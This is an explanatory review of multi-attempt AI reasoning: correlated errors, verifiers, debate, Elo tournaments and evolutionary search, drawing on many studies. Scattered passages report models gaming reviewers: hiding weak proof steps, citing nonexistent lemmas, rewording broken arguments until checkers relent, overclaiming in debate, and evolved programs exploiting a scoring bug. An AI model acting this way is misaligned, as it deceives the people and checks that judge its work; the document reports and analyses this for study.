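Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times for each item. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation *ρ* between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93. The effective number of independent judgments is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. However many judgments are made, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is at most two here. This limit applies to reducing error by averaging. A search for a rare right answer can still benefit from many more attempts, because the thousandth may be the only one that succeeds.

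### Changing the prompt or the model

The simplest way to make attempts differ is to raise the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. Liu asked Llama 3.1 8B whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made single answers less accurate but also less correlated. Taking a vote of five answers lowered accuracy by 0.06 percentage points at the lower temperature and raised it by 2.57 points at the higher one. A higher temperature can therefore be worthwhile when answers are put to a vote, even though the individual answers are less accurate.

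Different prompts can lead agents to try different approaches, as OpenAI intended in the cycle double cover run. Evidence from voting is mixed on whether this variety helps. When Liu reworded the question on every call to another small model, three votes scored 4.65 percentage points higher than one. But the temperature was also 2.0, so the rewording may not have caused the gain. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites research in which varied perturbations left the correlation between errors unchanged and did not raise the limit on what voting could achieve. Rewording a question probably does little when the model misunderstands the subject.

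Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

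The correlation between pairs of models also understates how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, and some shared failures may come from errors in the test. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the one school word problem that Llama 3 70B never solved in 10,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. Whatever the cause, when every model fails on a problem, a vote or any other rule that returns one of their answers fails too, so the share of such problems limits the group's accuracy.

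Most mixed groups of models score well below the share of questions that at least one member gets right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a second model could correct a weaker model's majority answers, but the pair had no clear advantage over the more accurate model alone. Mixing works better when the members are about equally good. Chen found that among such groups, one with weakly correlated errors beat one with strongly correlated errors.

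Tools may matter more than the choice of model. Epoch AI pooled its 32 GPT-5 runs on FrontierMath with 95 runs of other models and systems, and together they solved 57% of the problems. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, and it was the only one of these systems that could search the web.

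## How does the system know which answer is right?

Epoch AI could report that its pooled runs solved 57% of FrontierMath because it has the answers to check them against. A team working on an open problem has no answer key, so it needs a verifier. If the verifier cannot identify the one good attempt in 10,000, the other attempts only make it harder to find.

### Kinds of verifier

The most reliable verifiers are proof checkers such as Lean, whose small core program rejects even a fluent argument if any step does not follow from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps.

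Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. If someone translates the gem problem into Lean and reverses "35 fewer rubies than diamonds", so that the chest holds 210 rubies, Lean will accept a valid proof that there are 805 gems.

A proof can pass a machine check and still address the wrong question. The website Left to Solve invites people to use their agents on 45,232 open problems, and press reports in December 2026 credited it with 2,616 solutions. According to the blog post *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (Number 10, 2026), many of the machine-checked submissions addressed the wrong question. The post gives no count, so it is unclear how many of the 2,616 solutions are correct. OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in October 2026, 42% of them with a complete Lean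 proof. A few days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Translating mathematics into Lean also takes a lot of work. *QEDBench* (2026), a test of automated proof graders, gives this as the reason Lean-based test sets stay small. Even a perfect verifier does not help a team that never produces a correct proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with a budget of $300 per problem, and used Lean to check the proofs. GPT‑6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

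The harness can also test a candidate program by running it on a set of inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. It should hide the tests from the agents, which might otherwise write a program that handles only those inputs. Even without such cheating, a program may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to test. A numerical score is safer when the score is the goal. If the task is to fit as many circles as possible into a box, a short program can count the circles and check that none overlap.

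For most other work, the verifier has to be a model. Developers can train one on solutions that people or programs have marked right or wrong, then use it to score new ones. The easiest option is to ask the model that wrote the answer to judge it. However, *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models tend to approve their own solutions even when they are wrong, and *QEDBench* reports that models' grades for proofs match experts' grades poorly.

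A model trained as a verifier does not always perform better than a general model. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had various verifiers choose among 128 solutions to each of several competition mathematics problems. A trained verifier with 70 billion parameters got the right answer 55.4% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general reasoning model with 4 billion parameters and no verifier training, got it 72.4% of the time. The smaller model probably did better because it could reason about a solution before judging it, while the larger one only produced a score.

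### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose a team produces 10,000 candidate answers, of which 1% are correct. Its verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one check | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| After a second check with independent errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| After a second check with the same errors | 95 | 495 | 16% |

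A verifier that is right 95% of the time therefore leaves the team with a pile of accepted answers that are mostly wrong, because there were so many more wrong answers to begin with. In general, if *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and *e* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then

share of accepted answers that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

The odds that a candidate is correct start at 1 to 99. Each independent check it passes multiplies them by *s*/*e*, which is 19 here, so the odds are 19 to 99 after one check and 361 to 99 after two. A third check would bring the share of correct answers among accepted candidates to almost 99%. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts everything the first one accepted, and the odds stay at 19 to 99.

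Real checks usually fall between these cases, and closer to the bad one than one might hope. If the errors of the two checks have a correlation of 0.5, the second check accepts 52.5% of the wrong answers that got past the first, and the share of accepted answers that are correct rises only from 16% to 26%. Two copies of one model reading the same proof are likely to make a mistake at the same step. A second check is more useful if it works differently, for example by computing a few cases of a claim instead of reading the argument for it.

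### The ceiling on sampling

If the team keeps sampling and returns the first answer that its verifier accepts, that answer is right at most 16% of the time, however many attempts the team makes, because the formula does not depend on the size of the pool. With 500 attempts, the pool contains a correct answer in 99% of cases, but the team will usually have returned a wrong answer long before then.

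Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described this ceiling in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). They studied programming problems with short test suites and counted the programs that passed those tests but failed a much longer set. Weaker models wrote more such programs, so extra attempts could not raise a weak enough model to the level of a strong model's single attempt. They also showed that when wrong answers do damage, the best number of attempts is limited and can be small. The problems still unsolved after many attempts mostly have a tiny *p*, and nearly every program that passes the tests for them is wrong.

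With *p* = 0.0001 and the verifier from the table, only about 0.2% of accepted answers are correct. For half of them to be correct, *e* generally has to be about as small as *p*, which here means accepting no more than about one in every 10,000 wrong answers. A large team searching for a one-in-10,000 idea therefore needs a very strict verifier, which helps to explain why Lean matters for results like the Navier–Stokes proof.

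When the harness returns the solution that the verifier scores highest, more attempts can lower accuracy, because a bigger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to get a very high score. In the comparison by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, one weak verifier chose correctly on 36.0% of the competition problems when it had 32 solutions and on 31.0% when it had 128. The best verifier improved from 73.8% to 79.0% with the same increase.

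### Proving, criticising and repairing

If a verifier explains what is wrong with a proof instead of only accepting or rejecting it, the prover can repair the proof and submit it again, as the workers in Danus do.

Shao and colleagues built a model around this loop in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They first trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and grade it 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. A verifier rewarded only for its grade can get the grade right but make up the faults, so they added a check that the listed faults existed. They then trained the prover, using the verifier's grade as its main reward. The prover also had to grade its own proof, and it received more reward for reporting a fault than for declaring a faulty proof correct.

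On hard problems, the system writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then gives the best proofs and their criticisms back to the model to revise, and repeats the process until a proof passes all 64 checks or it reaches 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Repeated checks help catch faults that the verifier detects only occasionally. If one check has a 5% chance of detecting a fault, the chance that all 64 miss it is under 4%, provided the checks are independent. If the verifier can't evaluate the step at all, all 64 checks will miss the fault.

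*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which divides the loop among three agents. A generator writes a solution and a verifier looks for errors in it. A reviser fixes small errors, but if the errors are fatal, the generator starts again. The system can also stop and report that it has not found a solution.

Competition problems make such loops look more reliable than they are, because these problems have known, fairly short proofs. Feng and colleagues also ran Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of the solutions that its verifier had accepted, and found 137 of them fundamentally wrong. The other 63, just under a third, were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. The remaining 50 had the same defect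 as a Lean proof of the wrong statement.

### How First Proof graded AI proofs

First Proof is a series of tests that give AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, was not formally graded. Anyone could work on the ten problems for a week, and mathematicians discussed the results online. The organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved about eight of the problems and also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

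Even the developers could not always tell which proofs were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five proofs that the company considered very likely to be correct after experts commented on them. The company at first believed that a sixth, on problem 2, was also correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT‑5.5 Pro alone and three academic harnesses, two of which also relied mainly on GPT‑5.5 Pro. The organisers ran the systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours and no human help. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each of the 39 solutions to two or three referees from a group of 30 experts who met for two days at Harvard.

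The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions were minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without having the fix checked. Referees could not rate a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad writing or missing citations.

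Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution. By First Proof's later count, GPT‑5.5 Pro produced passing solutions to five, so half of its proofs failed, although its prompt told it not to return until it had a complete proof. The best harness, ProofCouncil, delivered solutions to nine problems, and seven of them passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that both scores might be one lower, because some solutions were on the borderline between minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil lets GPT‑5.5 Pro consult models from other companies when it is stuck, and it cost about $3,200 for the batch, compared with $117 for GPT‑5.5 Pro alone. It spent $951 of that on a metric geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress.

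In the third batch, in October 2026, entrants lost points for wrong answers but not for blanks. GPT‑6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems for $36, but it submitted answers to all ten and got three wrong despite the penalty (First Proof, 2026). Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems blank (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). ProofCouncil, now running mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, 52 times the cost of Astra alone. A harness running on the open-weight model Kimi K3 spent about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Repeated checking did not make up for a weaker model in this batch, though one such entrant's harness may also have been at fault.

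### Proofs that please the reviewer

The wrong proofs in these tests seldom looked wrong at first. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones, sometimes stating that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". They also cited papers for results that the papers do not contain. One solution to a probability problem depended on a lemma that the referees could not find in the works it cited, and they constructed a counterexample to the lemma.

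Litt has seen models bury a crucial mistake in a long, tedious calculation, and says that students make errors too but are "definitely not trying to make errors". Models can learn to hide mistakes without trying to make them. When a prover's reward in training depends on a reviewer's verdict, a bad proof that gets accepted because its weak step is hidden receives the same reward as a good proof.

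A repair loop creates the same pressure without any training. Suppose a proof can't be fixed, but the verifier has a 5% chance of accepting each new version. After 14 revisions, the chance that it has accepted at least one is just over half. Something like this happened in Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, where agents reworded broken arguments until the reviewers stopped objecting. Limiting the number of revisions helps, and so does a final check by a verifier that wasn't used in the loop. Rewarding the prover for admitting failure, as Shao and colleagues did, addresses the cause more directly.

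### Spending more on verification

Several groups in 2026 asked whether extra computation might do more good in checking answers than in producing them.

Singh and colleagues had models compare solutions in pairs. A model that rates one solution at a time from 1 to 10 has nothing to compare it with, and it often gives high marks to plausible wrong answers. With two solutions side by side, it only has to judge which is better and by how much. Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons, so they used the Swiss system from chess tournaments. The system first compares each solution with a few others, then mostly pairs solutions with similar scores, where the ranking is least certain. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one. With about 32 comparisons, this method picked correct programs and mathematical answers up to 10% more often than separate ratings did, and it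 was still ahead when both methods used the same number of model calls.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that judges all the solutions together. This small network reads the internal numerical states that the model produced while writing each solution, and estimates how likely each one is to be correct. Like a vote, it can use agreement as evidence, but it can also learn when agreement means little. On competition mathematics, it improved the choice among 64 solutions by up to 6%. It judges 16 solutions in 0.006 seconds, while a model that writes out its reasoning takes about 130 seconds. It is fast enough to monitor attempts in progress and stop them all once one answer looks good, which gave the same accuracy as earlier verifiers in less than half the time. The solutions came from a model with only 1.5 billion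 parameters, so the gain may differ for stronger models.

Both methods rely on what the model can see in the solutions. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the verifier tools to look for evidence outside the solutions. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of a set of office tasks in banking, law and consulting and compared the claims in the results. Where all ten runs agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Where the runs disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

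They therefore split the checking between two agents. One looks for evidence to settle the claims on which the runs disagree. The other tries to refute the claims on which all the runs agree. In their example, two reports give a company's revenue as $100 million and a third gives it as $120 million. The first agent finds that the lower figure comes from a superseded draft. The second finds that the amount is in euros, not dollars. Voting could not have corrected this error because all three reports made it.

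With Claude Opus 4.8, choosing among the ten runs in this way scored 4.1 points higher than a single run across five sets of such tasks, and correcting the chosen result with the evidence raised the gain to 6.4 points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 4.4 and 6.2 points. The verifier was the same model that had done the work, so the improvement did not come from a stronger judge. A verifier with the same tools but without the two roles and a list of common mistakes to look for got only about half of the gain from selection. The single run used less than a tenth of the computation, so these results don't show that ten runs and a verifier are the best use of the larger amount.

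Tools may also have helped on mathematics. The best verifier tested by Zhang, Fu and colleagues was a Qwen3-4B that they had trained to check solutions forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, running Python where a step needed calculation. It scored 79.0%, against 72.4% for the untrained Qwen3-4B, but they changed both the training and the tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tools.

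Long web searches leave a record of hundreds of steps, and a verifier that sees only the final answers misses most of the evidence. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran the small model GLM-4.7-Flash eight times on each of 150 hard search questions. At least one run was right on 59% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 33%, so voting lost nearly half of the correct answers the runs had found. They then gave another agent, running on the same model, tools to search the eight records and read selected passages. This agent was right on 56% of the questions and added 5.7% to the cost of the runs.

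A system can assess the records of its runs without having a language model write anything. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) trained a small network to score search runs by their evidence, including whether separate runs had found the same passage. On questions with short factual answers, the network's choice among eight runs scored 0.4 percentage points below a majority vote among 64.

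## What do debate and competition between agents add?

A verifier judges answers after the agents have written them. Agents can also use each other's answers while they work, either by revising their own or by competing to produce the best one. Both methods use more tokens than a simple vote, so they are worthwhile only if they produce better answers.

### Debate as first proposed

Du and colleagues introduced a form of debate in 2023 in which agents read each other's answers and then revise their own, as two agents did with the gem problem. The agents almost always agree after a few rounds.

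Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds of debate. On sums with six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote of three agents 69.0%, and a debate 81.8%. On school word problems, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Sometimes all three agents started with wrong answers and still ended with the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have produced.

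The comparison gave debate an advantage, because the debating agents wrote at least six answers to each question and the vote used only three. On the word problems, debate's four-point lead over voting was also about as large as the margin of error. Du and colleagues noticed that the agents agreed with each other easily, and that prompts that made them slower to agree led to longer debates and better final answers.

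### Tests against voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them debate. They gave five copies of a model seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They took a vote on the first answers, then let the agents debate and took another vote. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read all the others' answers.

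| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate did better than voting on some sets, including the medical questions with Qwen, but worse on average for both models. This was still true when each agent read only some of the others' answers, or when a central agent combined the answers. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates did about equally well.

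Later tests mostly gave similar results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its gains on some questions were largely offset by losses on others. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their own answers alone did at least as well as debating agents on hard multiple-choice questions, for all three models tested.

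Reading also takes up space that an agent could use for reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, write the room left for reasoning as

*g* = *W* − *q* − *c* − (*n* − 1)*m*

where *W* is the number of tokens available to each agent, *q* the length of the question, *c* a small overhead, *n* the number of agents and *m* the length of one message. With 4,000 tokens, a 200-token question, an overhead of 100 and 500-token messages, each agent in a debate of three has 2,700 tokens for reasoning. In a debate of eight, it has 200, which may not be enough to reach an answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with voting at 980 combinations of token limit and group size, using five open models and four sets of reasoning tasks. Voting did as well or better in 93% of them. Its lead was largest when tokens were scarce and almost disappeared when they were plentiful.

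### Why talking does not raise the average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives some weight to each possible answer and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. If the right answer has weight *a* and the wrong answers together have weight *b*, the chance of a right answer is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). The agent then reads *n* answers, including its own, and adds one to the weight of an answer each time it appears. If *r* of the *n* answers are right, the new chance is

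(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, so that *p* is 60%, and the agent reads five answers from equally good agents. If all five are right, its chance of being right rises to 80%. If only one is right, its chance falls to 40%. On average three are right, which leaves the chance at 60%. The chance is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Each debate may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but on average it does neither.

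This shows why debate may not help, but not why it can do worse than voting. A likely reason is that agents that have read each other's answers make the same mistakes, so a later vote has fewer independent opinions to combine. On the arithmetic questions, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote of five was right 99% of the time. Picking one of the five agents' first answers at random would also have been right 81% of the time. Debate brought the five below that, to 76% after two rounds and 67% after five, so they probably also talked each other out of some right answers.

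The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. It also assumes that each agent reads answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is.

New evidence violates the first assumption. If one agent in the search for board members finds a company's official filing, the others should accept it even if four of them had guessed differently. A verifier also violates it, because agents can then keep right answers and revise only wrong ones. Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect verifier by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. When they used the majority's answer in place of the correct one, debate improved, but only to about 76%.

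Differences in knowledge help a group only if its members can tell whose answer deserves more weight, for example because one of them gives a reason that another can check. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and another 50%. If they only count answers, the weaker agent improves and the stronger one gets worse. Choi and colleagues extended their proof to groups whose members differ in knowledge and found that a suitable measure of the whole group's belief still does not rise on average.

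Training might teach a model to do this. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) rewarded a model for right answers both before and after it read other answers. The training improved its results in debates and when it worked alone.

Agents can have a lively debate without changing their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, the models ended with the option they had chosen at the start. Because these questions have no right answers, the experiment could not measure whether debate improves accuracy.

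### Agents that propose and vote

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, tested a procedure partway between debate and voting. Four agents, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, could each propose an answer or vote for an existing one. A new proposal restarted the voting. Once all four had voted, the agent whose answer won wrote the final version, with access to the other answers and the reasons for the votes.

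The group scored 87.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 85.9% for Gemini, the best single model. The group was also slightly ahead on following instructions (88.0% against 87.4% for GPT-5), but behind on puzzles told as stories (68.3% against 69.6% for Gemini). None of these differences from the best single model was statistically significant. With the group, a user does not need to know in advance which model is best for a task, but has to pay for four models over several turns.

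The group often had the right answer and failed to choose it. At least one agent was right on 95.5% of the science questions, eight percentage points more than the group's final answers. One question asked how many of six stars a particular telescope instrument could measure. Claude correctly excluded Canopus, which is so bright that it would overload the detector, but the other three agents missed this and the group gave the wrong number. On another question, disagreement helped. Claude miscalculated the distance to a quasar, then noticed that the others' answers varied widely, checked again and found the right distance. Two other agents ended up choosing the same answer.

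In the standard procedure, agents could not see earlier votes or which model had written each answer. When Tian and colleagues made the votes visible, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Some agents gave the existing majority as a reason for their vote. Such votes add little information because they repeat a judgment the group has already counted. Tian and colleagues conclude that visible votes speed up agreement but can make the group settle on an answer too early.

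Showing voters which model had written each answer raised the share of GPT-5's votes that went to its own answer from 81.0% to 88.4%, and the share of questions that ended in a tie from 14.1% to 23.2%. Hiding both the votes and the names is an easy precaution, although the experiment covers only one set of questions.

### Setting agents to prove and to disprove

If all the agents share a wrong guess, neither debate nor voting is likely to correct it. An orchestrator can guard against this by assigning some agents to prove a statement and others to disprove it, regardless of what they guessed.

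Suppose 1,000 agents work on a conjecture that they consider 80% likely to be true, and that estimate is accurate. Each agent on the correct side has a 0.5% chance of finding a proof or a counterexample. If all 1,000 try to prove the conjecture, they succeed 99% of the time if it is true and never if it is false, or about 79% of the time overall. If 500 work on each side, they succeed 92% of the time either way. Having all of them try to prove it beats an even split only if the conjecture is more than about 92% likely to be true. The exact figures assume that proving and disproving are equally hard, but the basic case for splitting the agents does not, because adding agents to the correct side has diminishing returns and no number of agents can prove a false statement.

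The two groups can also help each other. An attempted proof that keeps failing at one step suggests where to look for a counterexample, and a failed search for counterexamples may show what one would need to look like. If the verifier accepts both a proof and a disproof, it has missed an error in at least one of them. OpenAI used opposing groups in the Navier–Stokes run, but in the cycle double cover run it told all the agents to assume that a proof existed, which would have wasted the whole run if the conjecture had been false.

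Assigning agents opposing sides works less well when they only have to persuade a judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of different models on finding mistakes in other models' answers. When the two debaters had to defend opposite verdicts, they misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims. With four of the six pairs, the judge scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone. When the debaters had to reach agreement instead, a strong model often gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one.

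The best results came from asking debaters to supply missing evidence, concede correct points and support their claims with quotations. Software then checked the quotations against the source. Lean can similarly check mathematical proofs.

### Tournaments and Elo ratings

Proof checkers cannot rank ideas for medical research. A system can instead compare such ideas in pairs and turn the results into ratings with the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If ideas A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected score of A is

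*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's new rating is *R*_A + *K*(*S*_A − *E*_A), where *S*_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. *K* controls how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose two new hypotheses start with a rating of 1200 and *K* = 32. Each has an expected score of ½, so the winner rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. If the winner then meets a hypothesis rated 1400, its expected score is 0.26. A win would raise its rating by 24 points, to 1240, and a loss would lower it by eight. Beating a stronger opponent raises a rating more, so the system can rank many hypotheses without comparing every pair.

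Google's AI co-scientist uses such a tournament to decide which research ideas deserve more work (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). One agent proposes hypotheses, a second reviews them with the help of web searches, and a third runs the tournament. New hypotheses start with a rating of 1200. The tournament agent compares the highest-rated ones through debates of several turns and lower-rated ones through a single comparison, which takes less compute. Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. Its versions enter as new competitors and the originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision doesn't remove a good hypothesis.

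Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computation. This is weak evidence of better science, because the system itself judges the matches and a rating only compares a hypothesis with others in the same pool. Gottweis and colleagues therefore ran the system on graduate-level science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often right, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. They compared the results with the average accuracy of 32 plain answers from the same model, Gemini 2.0, rather than with a vote among those answers, so the test does not show that a tournament selects better than voting.

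Human experts also ranked the outputs of the co-scientist and three single models on 11 research goals. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. KIRA6, one of three drugs that the co-scientist had proposed without earlier evidence, strongly inhibited one line of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This supports the hypothesis, but experts had picked the three drugs from the system's list, so the result does not measure what the tournament contributed.

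*CytoCoScientist* (2026) uses Elo ratings only to choose which four hypotheses to test each round. The evidence for or against each hypothesis comes from checking its predictions against patient data.

### Evolutionary search

When software can score every attempt, a system does not need a model to judge which attempts are better. It can keep the best ones and ask a model to vary them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve develops computer programs this way.

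*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a graph problem. The task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A person supplies a simple first program and an evaluator, which counts the lines and penalises forbidden loops. A model then writes variations of the program, the evaluator scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for the next generation. The programs usually search for a graph within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than writing one down directly. One compute-intensive call to the model can therefore start a search that covers millions of graphs with little compute.

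Selection helps because later attempts can build on earlier partial successes. In Epoch AI's ten-step problem, each attempt has an even chance of getting each step right, so solving it takes 1,024 independent attempts on average. If the score shows when a step is right and the system keeps that step, it needs about two attempts per step, or about 20 in total. This advantage disappears if the score does not improve until all ten steps are right. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the score does not reflect gradual progress.

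If the system kept only the top program, the population would soon fill with near copies of it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to preserve variety. The system can divide programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. Mixing models may help too. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only a strong model sometimes did worse than runs that also occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model suggested different approaches.

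AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The standard method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. This shows that the system can improve on the best earlier method, but it doesn't show how much selection contributed, because the comparison wasn't with the same number of programs written independently.

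Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem about inequalities with two to 20 parallel search threads, which shared their best results. With 20 threads, it beat the published record much sooner but needed more model calls in total, so someone who can wait would save calls by running a few threads for longer.

Programs produced by evolution can also exploit weaknesses in the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that some programs got high scores by returning an unexpected data type that the scoring function mishandled. A separate check can guard against false results. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved a program for bounding how fast the work of multiplying large matrices must grow. The researchers then recalculated the bound in exact fractions so that rounding errors could not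 produce a false record.

Several open systems now use the same loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

These systems usually call the model once for each new program. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead has an agent write each program and run its own experiments before submitting it for scoring. *AgentDiscover* (2026) also lets the agent choose which earlier attempts to build on. It clears the agent's context from time to time, which saves tokens and helps the agent find new ideas.

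## When does it help agents to talk to each other?

Debate often fails to beat a vote because the agents exchange little except opinions. Agents that work for hours with tools have more to share, such as a program that scored well or an experiment that failed. To measure the value of this exchange, researchers compare team@k, the result from *k* agents that communicate while they work, with best@k, the best result from *k* independent agents.

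### Identical agents with a shared log

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using teams with very little organisation. All the agents in a team run the same model with the same instructions, and they have no assigned roles or orchestrator. Each agent has its own context and scratch folder, and all of them can read and add to a shared log, a list of scores and a list of failed ideas.

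Each agent first claims a numbered slot and writes down its planned approach. If an agent with a lower number has already taken that approach, the higher-numbered agent must choose another. An agent should normally adopt a teammate's approach only when a measured result is clearly better, and should still keep one real difference, such as a parameter. After three attempts without improvement, it should switch to a different kind of approach.

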